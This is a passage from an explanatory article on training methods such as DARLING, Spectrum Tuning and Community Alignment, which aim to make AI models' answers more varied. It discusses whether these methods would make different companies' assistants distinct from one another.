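The methods that change the objective encourage each model to vary its own answers. DARLING's classifier compares an answer with seven others from the same model, never with a competitor's. Suppose two companies' models both start with the four answers in the earlier example. After ordinary training on biased ratings, they give the same answer 49% of the time. Setting γ to 1 lowers this to 30%, and preference matching lowers it to 26%. A person who asked each model for one joke would be less likely to get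 the same joke from both, but after asking each for twenty, they would still have heard the same four from both.

If every company used Spectrum Tuning to train its model to reproduce the full range of human answers, and succeeded, each model's answers would be highly varied, and all the models would have the same distribution. Two models' answers to the same request would match about as often as two people's do. That would be a large improvement on today's assistants, but it would not give any of them a distinctive character.

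Changing the data gives companies a better chance of making their assistants distinct. Negatively correlated candidate responses let a developer train toward values that its model rarely expresses, so two companies could end up with noticeably different assistants if they chose different goals. But if many companies used the same public dataset, their assistants might converge on the tastes of its 3,603 raters.

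No developer of a widely used assistant appears to have said that it trains with any of these methods. Meta researchers worked on Community Alignment, Diverse Preference Optimization and DARLING, but their papers report experiments on open Llama and Qwen models and don't describe use in a product. DARLING may be the easiest for a company to adopt, because most of its quality scores rose along with variety. But AI judges gave those scores, and a company would also want to know whether users prefer the answers.
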